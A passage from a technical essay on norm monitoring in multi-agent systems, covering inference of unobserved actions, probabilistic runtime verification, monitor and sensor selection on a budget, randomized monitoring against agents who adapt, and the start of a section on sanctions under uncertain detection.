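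Keeping the weakened norm secret would avoid encouraging these agents at first. But they could discover it by trying different speeds and noting which ones lead to fines, so secrecy offers little protection when the same agents pass the camera every day.

A more basic objection is that the designer may have no authority to change the norm. Criado and Such point out in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* that eBay and Amazon cannot rewrite trading laws to match what they can observe, and they raise the same problem for contracts in *Selective Norm Monitoring* (2016).

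For public laws, a partial answer is to weaken the enforcement rule and leave the law unchanged. According to Kallberg, Finnish speed enforcement typically tolerated speeds 15 to 20 km/h above the limit. Drivers within that tolerance were still breaking the law, and those who respected the law for its own sake still had a reason to slow down.

This answer is less convincing for contracts. If an aerospace company is entitled to compensation for every late repair, a weaker enforcement rule deprives it of money whenever a repair is late but the monitor cannot establish that. The company would have to agree to the weaker rule, and it might prefer to pay for better evidence. Criado and Such try to obtain some of the missing evidence without more cameras, by inferring unobserved actions from observed ones.

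## Inferring actions that no camera recorded

Suppose a car passes one camera and, eight minutes later, passes another ten miles down the road. Its average speed was 75 mph, so it must have broken a 60 mph limit somewhere in between, even though neither camera recorded it speeding. Criado and Such apply this reasoning to agents in general in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (preprint 2015, journal version 2017). They work out what agents must have done from the actions the monitor observed, without adding monitors or weakening the norm. Investigators already reason this way about black markets, where they cannot observe the illegal sales but can detect the money laundering that follows.

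### What an observed action reveals

The method needs a description of every action that agents can perform. Each description has three main parts:

- **Precondition:** what has to be true before the action.
- **Effects:** what becomes true or false afterwards.
- **Concurrent condition:** which other actions must, or must not, happen at the same time.

In the main example, the robots' only action is to move from one office to another. A robot can do this if it is in the first office and a corridor connects the two. Afterwards, it is in the second office and no longer in the first.

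Observing an action therefore gives the monitor facts about two states, the one before the action and the one after it. The monitor keeps these facts in a partial state, a list of what it knows to be true or false at a given moment. Anything missing from the list is unknown, whereas the aerospace prototype treated whatever it could not establish as false. If $A_t$ is the set of actions observed at step $t$, and the monitor missed at least one agent's action, the next partial state is

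$$p_{t+1} = \text{post}(A_t) \cup \text{pre}(A_{t+1}).$$

The first term contains the effects of the actions observed at step $t$. The second contains the preconditions of the actions observed at step $t+1$, so it adds facts about the past. If a camera records a robot leaving an office, the robot must have been in that office beforehand, even if no camera recorded it arriving. The monitor therefore has to wait one step before it judges what happened at step $t$.

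### Three robots and six offices

Three robots attend to requests in six offices, A to F. To avoid collisions, a norm forbids a robot to move into an office that another robot occupies when the move begins, even if the occupant leaves at the same moment. Cameras cover the corridors between A and B, B and C, and B and F. The robots all move at the same time, twice.

| Robot | Starting office | First move | Second move |
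|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | A | To B, recorded | To C, recorded |
| Robot 2 | D | To A, not recorded | To E, not recorded |
| Robot 3 | E | To A, not recorded | To B, recorded |

Robots 2 and 3 both break the norm on their first move, because Robot 1 is in A when they set off. The monitor knows where all three robots started, but the only first move it observes is Robot 1's, which complies. A basic monitor, which judges only recorded actions, therefore misses both violations. (Robot 3 breaks the norm again on its second move, because Robot 1 is in B when the move begins. The basic monitor can detect this one, since the cameras recorded both robots.)

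Reconstruction recovers the first moves as follows:

1. The second set of recordings shows Robot 3 leaving A, so Robot 3 was in A after the first move.
2. The monitor lists the first moves open to the two robots it did not observe. Robot 2 could have gone from D to A or E, and Robot 3 could have gone from E to A, D or F.
3. A robot cannot be in two offices at once, so Robot 3 did not go to D or F.
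4. Two combinations remain. In one, both robots went to A. In the other, Robot 2 went to E and Robot 3 went to A.
5. Robot 3's move to A appears in both combinations, so the monitor adds it to the record.
6. Robot 1 was in A when that move began, so Robot 3 broke the norm.

The monitor still can't determine whether Robot 2 went to A or E, but Robot 1 occupied A and Robot 3 occupied E, so Robot 2 broke the norm either way.

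The monitor also learns that Robot 2 is not in B, C or F, because it did not start there and neither possible move leads there. The monitor can use these facts to reconstruct the next move.

### Identified and discovered violations

Criado and Such call a violation "identified" when the monitor knows which action broke the norm, as with Robot 3, and "discovered" when the monitor knows only that the agent must have broken a norm, as with Robot 2. The car that covered ten miles in eight minutes also committed a discovered violation, because nobody knows where on the road it was speeding.

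The monitor discovers a violation by applying Bulling and colleagues' unanimity rule to one agent's possible actions at one step, instead of to whole runs. This also identifies the agent responsible.

The verdict on Robot 2 depends on the example's requirement that robots move at every step. The general method also allows agents to stay where they are. If Robot 2 could have waited in D, it might have complied, and the monitor would have to leave the verdict undecided. The verdict on Robot 3 would not change, because Robot 3 was in E before the first move and in A after it.

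The same detail makes it hard to justify a sanction for Robot 2, which had no way to comply. Robot 3 could have gone to F, which was empty. Criado and Such say that their method monitors norms and does not determine responsibility. They add that situations with only forbidden options can point to a badly designed norm, although agents sometimes put themselves in such situations, like a driver who starts to overtake and then has to speed. But a discovered violation doesn't always mean that the agent was trapped. The driver between the two cameras could have kept to 60 mph, and only the arrival time at the second camera shows that the driver didn't.

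If the possible actions carry different penalties, the designer also has to decide which penalty to apply. Criado and Such suggest that a system with a presumption of innocence should assume the least serious violation. The algorithm records one of the possible actions, which may be the wrong one. In the 2015 version of *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, it records that Robot 2 went to E, but the robot had gone to A. The error does not matter if the system responds to every violation in the same way, such as by banning the agent or watching it more closely.

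The method is less helpful for detecting violations of obligations. The monitor can confirm that an agent fulfilled an obligation by observing the required action, but it declares a violation only once it has identified every agent's action. This is stricter than necessary when the obligation applies to one agent. If Robot 1 must move to C and a camera records it moving to F instead, Robot 1 has broken the obligation whatever the others did, because each agent performs only one action per step. Criado and Such's definition would still give the verdict "unknown" if the cameras had missed another robot.

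### Searching combinations or single agents

The procedure in the example, which Criado and Such call full reconstruction, examines every combination of actions that the unobserved agents could have performed. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. If the cameras miss 20 robots that each have three possible moves, there are $3^{20}$ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Criado and Such give the worst-case running time as

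$$O\left(|Ag|^{|D| \times I_D}\right),$$

where $|Ag|$ is the number of agents, $|D|$ is the number of action descriptions and $I_D$ is the largest number of specific actions that one description covers.

Their approximate algorithm considers each agent separately, so for the same 20 robots it has only 60 moves to examine. If an agent has one possible action left, the algorithm adds that action to the record, updates the partial states and goes through the remaining agents again, in case the new facts rule out some of their actions. It stops when a round settles nothing new. Its worst-case running time is

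$$O\left(|Ag|^2 \times |D| \times I_D\right),$$

which is polynomial.

The approximation loses information about how agents' actions fit together. Suppose that pushing a trolley takes two robots, and the cameras miss only Robots 4 and 5. Robot 4 either pushed the trolley or entered a forbidden office, and Robot 5 cannot have been pushing. Full reconstruction rules out pushing because Robot 4 had no partner, so it identifies the forbidden entry. The approximate algorithm doesn't check for a partner and leaves both possibilities open. This can cause it to miss violations but not to raise false alarms, because the actions it leaves possible always include the one the agent performed.

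Even full reconstruction, which Criado and Such call complete because it considers every combination, can miss real violations. If Robot 2 could have waited in D, for example, no search of the same evidence would show whether it broke the norm. As published, full reconstruction also lacks a test for discovered violations, so it leaves Robot 2's case undecided even in the original example, where the approximate algorithm reports a violation. The test would be easy to add, since Robot 2 breaks the norm in both remaining combinations.

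### Detection rates in simulation

Criado and Such compared both algorithms with the basic monitor by simulating the robots in randomly generated buildings. The robots chose their moves at random for 100 steps, and Criado and Such repeated each simulation 100 times. The large buildings had up to 500 offices and 250 robots. Because full reconstruction could not handle most of these, they also ran small simulations with up to ten offices and five robots. The table gives the percentage of violations detected, with discovered violations in brackets.

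| Corridors with cameras | Large: basic | Large: approximate | Small: basic | Small: full | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 23 (9) | 16 | 32 | 38 (6) |
| 40% | 31 | 52 (12) | 32 | 68 | 72 (5) |
| 60% | 55 | 81 (10) | 56 | 88 | 91 (3) |
| 80% | 78 | 95 (4) | 76 | 99 | 99 (0) |

In the large buildings, inference roughly doubled the number of violations detected when a fifth of the corridors had cameras. With no cameras at all, no monitor detected any violations, because inference needs some observations to start from.

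The basic monitor's detection rate was lower than the share of corridors with cameras, probably because it has to observe a robot's move and determine that another robot was in the destination office.

The approximate algorithm outperforms full reconstruction in the small buildings only because it counts discovered violations. The robots' actions don't depend on one another, so the approximation loses little and the two methods identify almost the same number of violations.

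Inference works best when agents have few options. In a second experiment on large buildings, Criado and Such varied the number of corridors and set the number of cameras at random. When there were as many corridors as offices, the approximate algorithm detected 98 per cent of violations and the basic monitor 51 per cent. When a corridor connected every pair of offices, they detected 56 and 42 per cent.

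Full reconstruction had an advantage in a third set of simulations, which used random actions, obligations and prohibitions, and in which some actions required others to happen at the same time. With up to five agents and a 40 per cent chance of observing each action, full reconstruction detected 56 per cent of violations, the approximate algorithm 45 per cent and the basic monitor 32 per cent.

In the third set, the monitor can always observe when an agent does nothing, which gives it extra information. In groups of up to 500 agents, the approximate algorithm detected 44 per cent of violations even when the chance of observing any other action was zero. A monitor that could not distinguish an idle agent from one whose action it had missed would probably do worse.

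In all of these simulations, agents acted at random, so none tried to avoid the cameras. A robot trying to break the norm undetected could do so at moments when the monitor could not rule out that it had made a permitted move instead. The simulated worlds also matched the monitor's assumptions exactly, so the results show how many violations it misses but not how often it would wrongly flag a compliant agent in a real building.

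### Inferences that accuse the wrong robot

The method is sound only if its assumptions about the world are true. Each of the following failures could lead the monitor to report a violation that did not happen:

- **An action has an unexpected result.** Robot 3 sets off for F, which is empty, but a navigation fault takes it to A. The monitor assumes that actions always have the effects in their descriptions, so it concludes that Robot 3 chose to move to A.
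- **Something other than an agent changes the state.** A caretaker carries Robot 3 from E to A. The monitor concludes that the robot moved there by itself.
- **A camera misreads what it records.** Robot 3 goes to F, and Robot 2 goes to A and then B. The camera mistakes Robot 2 for Robot 3 on the way to B, so the monitor infers that Robot 3 had earlier moved into A.
- **The list of possible actions is incomplete.** Robot 2 takes a service lift from D to C, which is empty. The monitor doesn't know about the lift, so it concludes that Robot 2 must have gone to A or E and broken the norm.

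Each failure makes the monitor rule out the actual run, so the monitor is no longer correct. The camera's mistake is especially damaging because it leads the monitor to a false conclusion about an earlier move that no camera recorded.

Criado and Such mention that they could drop the assumption that only agents change the state if the monitor could observe state changes directly. For instance, a sensor that registered the caretaker picking up the robot would prevent the second mistake. The assumption about possible actions is harder to satisfy in open systems, where the designer may not know everything the agents can do. A discovered violation can be wrong if the designer overlooked even one possible action.

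Missing reports are much less of a problem than false ones. If a camera fails to record a move, the monitor treats the robot as unobserved and considers every move it could have made, including moves along corridors with cameras. Unlike the aerospace prototype, the monitor therefore doesn't accuse anyone just because a report is missing. When the cameras are reliable, however, the lack of a recording from a corridor with a camera proves that nobody moved along it, and the method doesn't use that evidence.

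### Estimating the probability of a violation

When several possibilities remain and only some of them violate the norm, Criado and Such's monitor reaches no verdict. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) instead calculates how likely each possibility is. The paper is about monitoring software as it runs. Recording every event slows the program down, so a monitor can skip some events, but this leaves gaps in the log.

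Their method fills the gaps using a hidden Markov model. In this model, the program moves at random between states that the monitor cannot observe. The model specifies the probability of each move and of each event in a given state. The designer can learn these probabilities from logs recorded while nothing was skipped.

A second component, the checker, follows the rule that the program should obey. Like the flag in Alechina and colleagues' method, it keeps track of how things stand so far, such as whether an instruction is still waiting for an answer. At each step $t$, the algorithm calculates $\alpha_t(i, m)$, the joint probability of the events observed so far, the program being in state $i$ and the checker being in state $m$. If the next event is missing, the update is

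$$\alpha_{t+1}(j, n) = \sum_{i,\,m} \alpha_t(i, m)\, A_{ij}\, p_j(m, n).$$

$A_{ij}$ is the probability that the program moves from state $i$ to state $j$, and $p_j(m, n)$ is the probability that an event produced in state $j$ takes the checker from $m$ to $n$. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways the missing event could have led to each outcome. For a longer gap, the algorithm repeats the calculation for each missing event. If the gap's length is unknown, the algorithm averages over the possible lengths, weighted by their probability.

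Stoller and colleagues test the method on a simulated Mars rover. The rule is that every command must eventually succeed, without a failure being reported first. In the model they use as an illustration, once the rover has passed a command to an instrument, there is a 93 per cent chance that the next event is a report from the instrument, and 97 per cent of reports are of success. Suppose a log contains the command and its transfer to the instrument, followed by one missing event, and then ends. The probability that the rover obeyed the rule is

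$$0.93 \times 0.97 \approx 0.90.$$

The remaining 10 per cent consists of a 3 per cent chance that the instrument reported a failure and a 7 per cent chance that it reported nothing.

Stoller and colleagues generated 200 logs of 200 commands each, about half of which obeyed the rule. They used half the logs to learn the probabilities and the other half for testing, with 47 per cent of events hidden. They then grouped the test logs by estimated probability and compared each group's average estimate with the proportion of its logs that actually obeyed the rule. The average difference was 0.02. When they ignored the gaps and checked the remaining events as if they were the whole log, the difference was 0.31.

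This result measures only whether the probabilities are accurate on average, not whether they distinguish logs that obeyed the rule from logs that broke it. A monitor that assigned every log a probability of 50 per cent would also score well, since about half of the logs obeyed the rule, but it would be useless for deciding which ones to investigate. The monitor also relied on information that a real one would not have, as Stoller and colleagues acknowledge. When they divided each log into separate records for individual commands, they used the original log to put each gap in the right record.

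Knowing where records have gaps can make a model learned from them much more accurate. *Learning Hidden Markov Models When the Locations of Missing Observations are Unknown* (2022) compares learning methods and finds very large errors when a method ignores the gaps or guesses their positions at random.

### Proof or probability

A hidden Markov model can represent actions with uncertain results and sensors that sometimes misread, both of which Criado and Such exclude. It can also estimate the probability of a violation that cannot be proved. Suppose that Robot 2 is allowed to wait in D, and past logs show that robots in its position wait a fifth of the time. Criado and Such's monitor cannot determine whether Robot 2 broke the norm, while the hidden Markov model gives an 80 per cent probability that it did. A designer could reasonably send somebody to check. But if the designer sanctioned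 every robot in this position, a fifth of the sanctions would fall on robots that had waited.

The estimate also depends on agents behaving in the gaps as they did in the logs used for learning. A robot that complied whenever the designer recorded everything, and broke the norm only when nobody was recording, would receive a low probability of violation. Inference from preconditions and effects does not have this weakness, because it relies only on what an agent can do.

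Even without deliberate cheating, a learned model only approximates the system. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that some techniques based on learned hidden Markov models give no conservative estimate of risk, so they may underestimate the danger. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) instead describes an algorithm that determines in advance whether a temporal logic formula can be monitored soundly when some events are temporarily lost, and builds a monitor accordingly.

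*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) is stricter, requiring the verifier to establish that its evidence is complete before it gives a definite verdict. Criado and Such impose a similar requirement before declaring that an agent broke an obligation. Such a requirement would be too strict for their prohibitions, since the evidence against Robot 3 is conclusive even though nobody knows where Robot 2 went.

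Filling gaps can also take more processing than avoiding them. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013), a follow-up to the rover study, reports that the calculations for the gaps often took more than ten times as much processing as monitoring the events. Stoller and colleagues had skipped events to save processing time, so a designer with the same aim might do better to choose more carefully which events to observe.

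## Choosing what to observe on a limited budget

A monitor on a limited budget will miss some violations, so researchers try to choose the observations that make the best use of the budget. In *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi (2017) choose which monitors to install before the system starts. In *Selective Norm Monitoring*, Criado and Such choose which agents to watch at each step, and in later work Criado chooses which sensors to buy.

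### Placing monitors to prevent the most harm

In the model Krzisch and colleagues use, a norm requires or forbids an action in a given context, and each norm has a number for the harm that breaking it does to society. In one of their examples, failing to drive on the left in England does 20 units of harm. A monitor reads certain facts about the state and has a price. A placement specifies which monitors read the state before an action and which read it afterward. The placement covers a norm if the monitors' combined readings are enough to detect a violation.

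Let $P$ be a placement, $N_P$ the norms it covers, $C_n$ the harm from breaking norm $n$, $D_m$ the price of monitor $m$ and $B$ the budget. The problem is

$$\max_P \sum_{n \in N_P} C_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m \in P} D_m \le B.$$

Krzisch and colleagues assume that the penalty is large enough to deter any violation the monitors can detect, so each covered norm contributes its full harm to the total.

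Each monitor can read the state before the action, after it, both or neither, so $|M|$ monitors allow $4^{|M|}$ placements, which is more than a million for ten monitors. Choosing the best placement within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Krzisch and colleagues do not prove this, but a simple case shows it. If every norm needs one monitor of its own, the designer faces the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem in which one must pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit.

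### The best single monitor and the best pair

Suppose a town has two norms. One forbids driving while drunk, which does 10 units of harm, and the other forbids parking in the ambulance bay, which does 6. Three monitors are on sale for 1 unit each, and the town has a budget of 2:

- A breath tester establishes whether a person leaving the bar is drunk.
- A road camera identifies who is driving.
- A bay sensor detects parked cars.

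| Monitors bought | Norm covered | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Breath tester | None | 0 |
| Road camera | None | 0 |
| Bay sensor | Parking | 6 |
| Bay sensor and breath tester | Parking | 6 |
| Bay sensor and road camera | Parking | 6 |
| Breath tester and road camera | Drink-driving | 10 |

The bay sensor is the best monitor to buy alone, but the best pair is the tester and the camera. The tester cannot establish that a drunk customer drove home, and the camera cannot establish that a driver is drunk, so each is useless without the other. The value of a monitor therefore depends on which others the town has. The tester adds 10 if the town already has the camera, but nothing if it has only the bay sensor. Overlap reduces a monitor's value, so a second camera on the same stretch of road would add nothing.

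Checking every placement finds the best pair but takes too long in large systems, so Krzisch and colleagues propose three faster methods:

- **Naive:** buy monitors in order of how many norms each can at least partly check. In the town, each monitor is relevant to one norm, so this gives no reason to prefer any of them.
- **Norm independence:** start with the most harmful violation and buy the cheapest placement that covers it, then move on to the next norm. This finds the best pair, because drink-driving comes first.
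- **Add and update:** start with the norm that prevents the most harm per unit of extra cost, treating monitors already bought as free. Parking offers 6 per unit and drink-driving only $10/2 = 5$, so the town buys the bay sensor and can no longer afford both of the others.

Add and update was nevertheless the more accurate of the last two methods in almost all of the eight domains tested, which included drink-driving and standard test problems for planning software, such as stacking blocks. Both methods beat the naive one. Add and update solved a problem with almost 300 norms in under a second, while brute force became impractical with relatively few norms.

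These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Add and update matched the best possible placement in three domains, but the comparison covers only the few small problems that brute force could solve. Krzisch and colleagues also simplified the task by assuming that the monitors can always read the state after an action. In the town, this would mean a free road camera. They don't prove a lower limit on how well either greedy method performs, and add and update can do much worse than it does in the town if monitoring a cheap, minor norm uses up money needed for an expensive, serious one.

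### Predicting which agents to watch

Criado and Such's monitor can observe only a fixed number of agents at a time, but it can switch between them at every step. It first lists the actions that each agent could perform next, given what the monitor knows about the state. It then ranks the agents by

$$R(\alpha) = \frac{|I_\alpha|}{|P_\alpha|} \times \frac{|C_\alpha|}{|P_\alpha|}.$$

$P_\alpha$ is the set of actions that agent $\alpha$ could perform. $I_\alpha$ contains those that might break a prohibition or fulfil an obligation, and $C_\alpha$ contains those that would certainly do so. The monitor watches the agents with the highest ranks.

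One example is a file-sharing system that forbids users to open a file that another user has open. User 2 has file 1 open, and the monitor can watch only one user.

| User | Possible next actions | Forbidden actions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | Log in | None | Not needed |
| User 2 | Upload, download or close file 1 | None | 0 |
| User 3 | Log out, open file 1 or open file 2 | Open file 1 | $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$ |

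The paper gives the last rank as 0.17, but the product is about 0.11. User 1 has only one possible action, so the monitor records it without looking. The monitor watches User 3, who opens file 1, and detects the violation.

The ranking counts options without accounting for what agents want, so it in effect treats all options as equally likely. Criado and Such suggest giving more weight to agents that have often broken norms, but their monitor does not do this.

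Multiplying the two fractions can make the monitor neglect agents because it has too little information about the norms that apply to them. Suppose the monitor loses track of whether anybody has file 2 open. Opening the file might then break the norm, but would not certainly do so. A user whose only risky option is file 2 therefore has no action in $C_\alpha$ and gets a rank of zero, the same as a user who cannot break any norm.

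Criado and Such compared their monitor with one that picks agents at random. They ran simulations with up to 100 agents acting at random, and a case study based on more than 2,900 US state laws on patient confidentiality. In the case study, doctors receive requests for patient data and decide at random whether to check the law before replying. The table gives the percentage of violations detected when the monitor considers each agent's options separately.

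| Agents observed | Simulation: random choice | Simulation: ranking | Case study: random choice | Case study: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 26 | 20 | 33 |
| 40% | 26 | 43 | 40 | 57 |
| 60% | 40 | 61 | 60 | 77 |
| 80% | 52 | 76 | 80 | 95 |

Ranking detected 57 per cent more violations on average in the simulations and 32 per cent more in the case study. In groups of up to five agents, Criado and Such also tested a version that searches combinations of actions, which detected a further 11 per cent but, like full reconstruction, is too slow for large groups. They do not report running times for either version, so the results do not show how much extra processing the ranking takes.

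### Buying sensors once

In many systems, sensors are hard to redirect once installed. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) therefore selects a set of sensors once, before monitoring begins. Each sensor has a price and lets the monitor observe certain actions and facts.

The running example is a smart home with three norms. Two forbid residents from turning the thermostat up or down, and the third forbids opening a window while the air conditioning is on. A climate sensor, which costs 5, covers the thermostat and the air conditioning. A window sensor costs 1. The owner has a budget of 5.

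Suppose the owner buys only the window sensor. The monitor starts with a complete record of the initial state and drops any fact that an unobserved action could have changed. It keeps the fact that the window is closed, because the sensor would have registered someone opening it, but drops the state of the air conditioning, which somebody could have switched on unobserved. When a resident then opens the window with the air conditioning on, the monitor detects the forbidden action but can't determine whether the norm is in force, so it returns "unknown" and misses the violation.

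The monitor can also establish that somebody broke an obligation if it knows that the obligation came into force and has expired, and a working sensor that would have registered the required action registered nothing. Criado and Such's reconstruction method does not use this absence of a reading as evidence.

Criado proves that everything the monitor records about the state is true and that every violation or fulfilment it reports is real. Both proofs assume that sensors never miss or misread anything within their range. For sensors that sometimes miss events, Criado describes in an appendix a version of the monitor that infers nothing from the absence of an observation. This version is still sound but can no longer detect violated obligations.

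### Coverage and detection

To decide which sensors to buy, Criado's method scores each set of sensors by adding up its coverage of every norm. Coverage is the share of a norm's elements (the regulated action and the conditions that start and end the norm) that the sensors can observe. The climate sensor scores $1 + 1 + 2/3 = 8/3$ and the window sensor scores $1/3$, so the owner should buy the climate sensor. The monitor can then check both thermostat norms but misses any window opened while the air conditioning is on.

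Finding the set with the highest score within a budget is NP-hard, but the score is submodular, which means that a sensor never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. If $A \subseteq B$ and $s$ is a sensor outside $B$, then

$$v(A \cup \{s\}) - v(A) \ge v(B \cup \{s\}) - v(B).$$

Criado uses this property to select sensors with an existing algorithm, CELF. It runs two greedy searches, one that adds the sensor with the highest score and one that adds the sensor with the highest score per unit of cost, and keeps the better result. This result always scores at least $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 1/e)$, or about 32 per cent, of the best possible score.

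However, the guarantee applies to coverage, not to detection, which is not submodular. The window sensor alone cannot check any of the three norms, but adding it to the climate sensor makes it possible to check the third. The window sensor therefore improves detection more when the climate sensor is already selected, whereas it adds $1/3$ to the coverage score in either case.

In the town, maximising coverage leads to the wrong purchase. In Criado's form, the first norm forbids driving, takes effect when a person is drunk and ends when they are sober. The tester covers two of these three elements and the camera covers one. Criado lets designers weight norms by importance, so the harm figures can serve as weights.

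| Pair | Weighted coverage | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bay sensor and breath tester | $6 + 10 \times 2/3 \approx 12.7$ | 6 |
| Breath tester and road camera | $10$ | 10 |
| Bay sensor and road camera | $6 + 10 \times 1/3 \approx 9.3$ | 6 |

Even with a perfect search, the town would buy the bay sensor and the tester, although the tester cannot help detect any violation without the camera. Krzisch and colleagues had similarly objected that an earlier version of the method did not consider whether the chosen sensors can monitor any norm. The 2018 paper adds an analysis that sorts norms into perfectly detectable, partially detectable and undetectable. This analysis would reveal the town's mistake, but the selection algorithm does not use it.

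*A Practical Resource-Constrained Norm Monitor* (Criado, 2017) outlines the earlier version, which also weighted each norm by an estimate of how likely it was to apply. The 2018 version drops these weights, so unless the designer supplies others, a norm that almost never applies can receive as much of the budget as one that applies every day.

### How well the selection performs

Criado tested the 2018 monitor in randomly generated systems with 100 agents and up to 50 sensors, and in smaller ones with five agents and up to ten sensors. She also tested it in four benchmark domains in which a single agent plans how to reach a goal, to which she added random norms and sensors. She compared it with three other monitors. The first chose the cheapest sensors first, and the second used the 2016 predictions to choose new sensors at every step. The third, the optimal monitor, tried every set of sensors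 within the budget and kept the one that detected the most.

The table gives the results of the experiments that varied the budget, counting violations and fulfilments together.

| Rival | Random systems | Benchmark domains |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest sensors first | 7–16% more detected | 7–12% more detected |
| New choice at every step | 1–4% fewer detected | 17–114% more detected |
| Optimal, small systems only | 89% of the optimal number | Not tested |

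The comparison with the optimal monitor is stricter than it looks, because that monitor uses whichever set detected the most during the run, which no designer could know beforehand.

Criado's method has a modest advantage over buying the cheapest sensors, and its size depends on the budget. In the large systems, with a fifth of the money needed to buy every sensor, Criado's method made 30 per cent of norms perfectly detectable, compared with 26 per cent for the cheapest sensors. With three-fifths of the money, both reached 67 per cent.

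Choosing again at every step worked badly in three of the four benchmark domains, where the agent had so many possible actions that its next one was hard to predict. Constant switching also prevents the monitor from establishing that an action never happened, because the sensor for that action was off part of the time. In the random systems, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, but choosing once took 71 to 94 per cent less time.

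### Agents that learn where nobody looks

All of these tests used agents that ignored the monitor. Those in the simulations acted at random, the doctors checked the law at random, and the agents in the benchmark domains pursued their goals regardless of sensors. Criado mentions that hackers can partly evade network monitoring, but no experiment includes an agent that tries to evade monitoring.

Krzisch and colleagues come closest to modelling how agents respond to monitoring, since they assume that agents stop breaking any norm the monitors cover. But they do not model what those agents do instead. If the town installs the breath tester and the camera, drivers may discover that nobody checks the ambulance bay and start parking there. In the model, the harm from illegal parking stays at 6 no matter how many drivers do this.

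A fixed set of sensors is the easiest to exploit, because an agent needs to find the gap only once. In the smart home with the climate sensor, a resident can open the windows whenever they like. Criado and Such's monitor changes its targets, but by a fixed rule that an agent could learn. An agent with one forbidden option among three has a rank of $1/9$, while an agent with one among ten has a rank of $1/100$. If the monitor can watch only one agent and another always ranks higher than the agent with ten options, that agent can break the norm indefinitely. Giving more weight to past offenders would not help, because the monitor never observes this agent's offences.

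Random selection would remove the predictable gap. Criado and Such use it only as a baseline for their method, and neither Krzisch and colleagues nor Criado's 2018 paper considers it. Suppose 70 drivers speed on a town's main road each day and 30 on a side road, and the town has one camera that catches everyone on the road it covers. If the camera stays on the main road, it catches 70 drivers a day until they all switch to the side road, and then none. If the town tosses a coin each morning to choose the road and keeps the result secret, the camera catches 50 a day on average, wherever the drivers go. Randomising therefore catches fewer drivers than the fixed camera if they never adapt, but its average doesn't fall if they do.

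Security research has studied adaptive opponents for longer. Agmon, Kraus and Kaminka (2011), in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, assume an opponent who knows the patrol and attacks its weakest spot, so they randomise the robots' movements to maximise the chance of detection at that spot. An and Tambe (2012) report that Los Angeles International Airport has used software since 2007 to randomise its road checkpoints and dog patrols.

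These methods do not transfer directly to norms. Krause, Roper and Golovin's *Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments* guarantees near-optimal random strategies only if detection is submodular, and the window sensor shows that norm detection may not be. Randomising also makes obligations harder to monitor. If a lecturer has ten days to return feedback and the monitor independently watches each day with probability one half, it has a complete record only once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases. If the monitor instead decides at random, once per deadline, whether to watch all ten days, it would have a complete record half the time, provided that the lecturer cannot find out the decision.

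A monitor with fixed sensors can still randomise what it observes. In *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection*, Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2026) install sensors permanently but randomise the direction each one faces, drawing a new arrangement every hour or day. They calculate the probabilities by treating the choice as a game against an intruder who picks the path where detection is least likely. They then use the outcome of that game to decide where to install the sensors, so the placement accounts for an intruder who adapts.

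The draw can even take place after the agent has acted. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, agents submit posts to a website, and the system decides only afterwards whether anyone will check a given post, so an agent can't know in advance that it could safely post forbidden content. The decision can wait because the post is still there when the check begins. A speed camera, however, has to be running before the driver arrives, because the car's speed can't be measured afterwards.

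## Incentives when detection is uncertain

A monitor that checks at random misses some violations, so whether breaking a norm is worthwhile for an agent depends on both the sanction and the detection probability, the chance that the monitor notices a given violation. An agent may also misjudge that chance, and *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) examines this case. If the system relies on its own agents to do the checking, they need an incentive to do it.

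### A decision process with norms

Meneguzzi and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another in an uncertain world. It consists of:

- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T$, where $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R$, where $R(s)$ is what the agent gains or loses by visiting state $s$.

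The model includes a set of norms $N$, a penalty for each norm, and a detection function $D$ that gives each norm a detection probability between 0 and 1. It evaluates compliance one state at a time, so it can represent a norm with a deadline only if the state records how much time is left.

The agent looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, with the highest expected total reward. If it knows the detection probabilities, it can treat each penalty as a cost weighted by the chance of paying it. Its expected reward in state $s$ is then

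$$R(s) - \sum_{n \text{ violated in } s} D(n)\, \rho_n(s),$$

where $\rho_n(s)$ is the size of the penalty for breaking norm $n$ there. Detection depends only on the norm, so the model does not suit a fixed speed camera, which catches every speeding driver at one spot and nobody elsewhere.

### When illegal parking pays

The paper's example is the Parking World, a 5 × 5 grid that a driver crosses from one corner to the opposite corner. At each step the driver moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. The driver receives a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner and −0.04 for each visit to an ordinary cell. A norm forbids stopping in the middle cell. A driver who stops there receives −1 if the monitor detects the violation and 0.5 if it doesn't.

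With detection probability $p$, one stop is worth on average

$$0.5(1 - p) - p = 0.5 - 1.5p.$$

Parking therefore stops being worthwhile at $p = 1/3$. If the driver would otherwise spend the step in an ordinary cell and lose 0.04, the threshold rises to 0.36. The paper does not calculate these thresholds, but they follow from its payoffs.

So does the sanction that an organisation needs at other detection probabilities. If a caught driver receives $-s$ instead of −1, parking breaks even when $0.5(1 - p) = ps$, which gives

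$$s = \frac{0.5(1 - p)}{p}.$$

| Detection probability | Average pay-off with a sanction of 1 | Sanction at which parking breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.485 | 49.5 |

### Rare checks and severe penalties

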